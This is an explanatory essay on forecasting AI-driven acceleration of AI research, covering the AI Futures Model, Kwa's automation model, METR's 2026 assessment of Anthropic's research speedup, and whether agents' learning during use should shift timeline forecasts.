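The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model simulates AI progress as a loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. One important milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe two serious weaknesses of this method: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how fast horizons will grow as effective compute rises.

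In August, the project therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses revenue, and the other, which the project prefers, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, they would work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two.

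Thomas Kwa of METR, a lead author of the paper that introduced time horizons, published a simpler model in February 2026. In it, the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI has automated rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. People then spend all their time on the tasks that remain, so a staff of L people gets as much done as

L / (1 − f)

people would without AI. The model's central forecast at the time put 99% automation in about 2032.

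Neither model has a separate term for learning during use. In both, AI's abilities depend on effective compute, and an agent that saves a note about a faulty GPU changes neither the training compute nor the training algorithms. The data used in a forecast can still reflect such learning. Time horizons exclude it because they come from blank-start tests, but reported uplift and revenue come from agents in real use, with any notes and scripts they have kept. The August change may therefore have brought some learning into the AI Futures forecast.

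Kwa's formula treats automated tasks as taking no time, so an agent that learns to do them faster doesn't increase output. Experience helps only if it lets agents take over tasks that people still do. Raising f from 50% to 55% increases output by 11%, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it. A small gain in reliability from practice could therefore have a small effect now and a large one shortly before full automation.

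### Counting the same gain twice

A forecaster who multiplies a trend by 1.42 to allow for learning counts the learning twice if the trend already includes it. Suppose a lab's researchers worked twice as fast with AI last year and four times as fast this year. Extending the trend gives a factor of eight next year. If the agents already had their notes when those speedups were measured, the factor of eight includes the gain from learning, and raising it to 11 would be a mistake.

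Extending the trend in total speedup can also overestimate future speedup. Suppose the total doubled from two to four over the past year, while learning's contribution rose from a factor of 1.1 to 1.42. The agents' speedup without experience then rose from 1.8 to 2.8, an increase of 55%. At that rate, it would reach 4.4 next year. Learning would raise that to 6.2 if its contribution stays at 1.42, or to 7.3 if it reaches the ceiling of 1.67. Both totals are below the eight given by extending the trend, because some of the past growth came from learning, whose contribution is limited.

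Benchmarks that start an agent with no memory of earlier work leave out what it learns in use, so it makes sense to add the effect of learning when using a score to estimate performance on the job. But the agents that helped build the newest model may have had months of notes. If those notes sped up the research, they also raised the new model's score, so the benchmark trend already includes their contribution to the pace of progress.

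### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest public evidence on how much AI is speeding up a leading lab comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

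METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

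The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for that drop, which are that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the change to a single jump.

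METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

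Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The full evidence may therefore support the conclusion more strongly than the public evidence does, but it would not make it certain.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. The private version's central estimate was just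 under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report, from February. In May, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

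### What the assessment can reveal about learning in use

The 1.9 measures how fast new models improve on benchmarks. Agents' experience could have contributed to it by speeding up Anthropic's research, but so could better models, more agents per researcher, and researchers getting better at using agents. METR's 80% combines all of these effects.

A rough calculation suggests that learning in use could be useful and still be a minor cause of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that, allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Anthropic's researchers might need to work about ten times as fast for AI to double the overall pace. If experience contributes a factor of 1.4, as in the worked example, everything else has to contribute a factor of about 7.

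Anthropic could test more directly whether experience helps by giving the same research tasks to two copies of an internal model, one with its accumulated notes and one without, and comparing how much staff time each needs. It could also track research output in the weeks between new models. A steady rise would be weak evidence that experience helps, since staff getting better at using the model could also cause it.

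### The move to 2027

The AI Futures Project responded to METR's assessment with a new forecast five days later. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, equal to the old pace plus 80% of the extra 0.9. This puts actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the project published in 2025. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

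All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

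Several methods contributed to the new forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
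| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Several of these results use data on the same company over the same year, so they are not fully independent. The February date needs the most caution because the forecasters got it by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimated speedup of 1.7, and such futures were very unlikely under the model. If METR's estimate is too high, they kept the wrong simulations. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

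The update starts from Anthropic's actual pace, so it already includes the effect of whatever the company's agents learned in use. Bringing the 2027 forecast forward again to allow for learning makes sense only if you expect learning to improve faster than it has so far.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely accepted METR's findings but later argued that forecasters were updating too quickly. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experimental compute when they become more productive. In one published model that Tadepalli uses, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself speed up overall progress 1.24-fold, so AI labour would account for much less of the speedup.

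Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers anything like ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speedup in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply a labour speedup of only about 1.3 times, and overall progress 10% to 12% faster.

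This objection weakens the estimates of labour uplift more than METR's benchmark result. OpenAI's survey covers a different company and its questions are about hypothetical trades, so it can't rule out that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast. But it does show that the implied speedup depends heavily on how the question is asked. The answers range from 1.3 to 12, so a factor of 1.4 from learning could be most of AI's contribution or a small part of it.

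### Does a lack of on-the-job learning hold AI back?

In a well-known essay of June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements over months. A language model starts each session with the same abilities, and its user can only adjust the prompt. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next one. He guessed that AI wouldn't learn on the job as easily as a person until about 2032.

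An agent with written memory is much like the next saxophone student, since it reads instructions based on someone else's attempts. The leading models' flat scores at Earthborne Rangers in July 2026 supported Patel's view, but by the autumn the newest models were improving at that game almost as much as people. Agents can evidently learn more from such instructions than the comparison implied, at least in a game whose rules stay the same.

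Patel's forecast has changed a good deal. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel cites METR's assessment and AI's rapid progress in areas where a program can check the answer.

However, in a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still argues that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. The two views are compatible if AI research needs less on-the-job learning than most jobs do. Much of it is done in code and has measurable results, and a lab can train its next model on that kind of work. Automated researchers might then arrive before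 AI learns well on the job, and could work on that problem themselves.

Some people expect a sharp break in the trend once AI learns well during use, and Patel's 2025 essay also includes the argument for this. If copies of one model work across the economy and pool what they learn, the model gains experience of nearly every job at once, which no person could. On an 80% curve, if 10,000 copies each did a task once and pooled their lessons perfectly, the next attempt would take 5% of the original time.

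But the share of repeated work still limits the speedup. Those 10,000 copies get a speedup of only 1.6 if 40% of the work repeats, and 10 if 95% does. A sharp break therefore requires lessons that carry over to work that looks new, such as choosing a research direction. No study of long-running research agents has measured such a gain. A sharp break would also require agents to combine thousands of sets of notes without passing on one another's mistakes.

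One reason to expect a modest effect is that companies replace their models quickly. In the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an agent that finished one experiment a week would have completed about eleven, which on an 80% curve cuts the repeated work by a little over half. If each new model starts over and gains about as much from practice as the last, experienced agents keep a constant lead over inexperienced ones. The gains from ReasoningBank's lessons and ACE's playbook would equal one to three months of progress on METR's time-horizon trend. That lead would bring automated research forward by about as many months without changing the trend's slope.

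Two developments would weaken that case. A new model can use notes written by an older one instead of starting over, although some memory systems lose many facts in the switch. Newer models may also gain more from practice than older ones, as they do in Earthborne Rangers. The gap between experienced and inexperienced agents would then grow with each release, and forecasts based on tests of inexperienced agents would increasingly underestimate what experienced agents can do.

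Better learning wouldn't settle the wider dispute about timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, by next year. That would presumably take a lot of learning during play, yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
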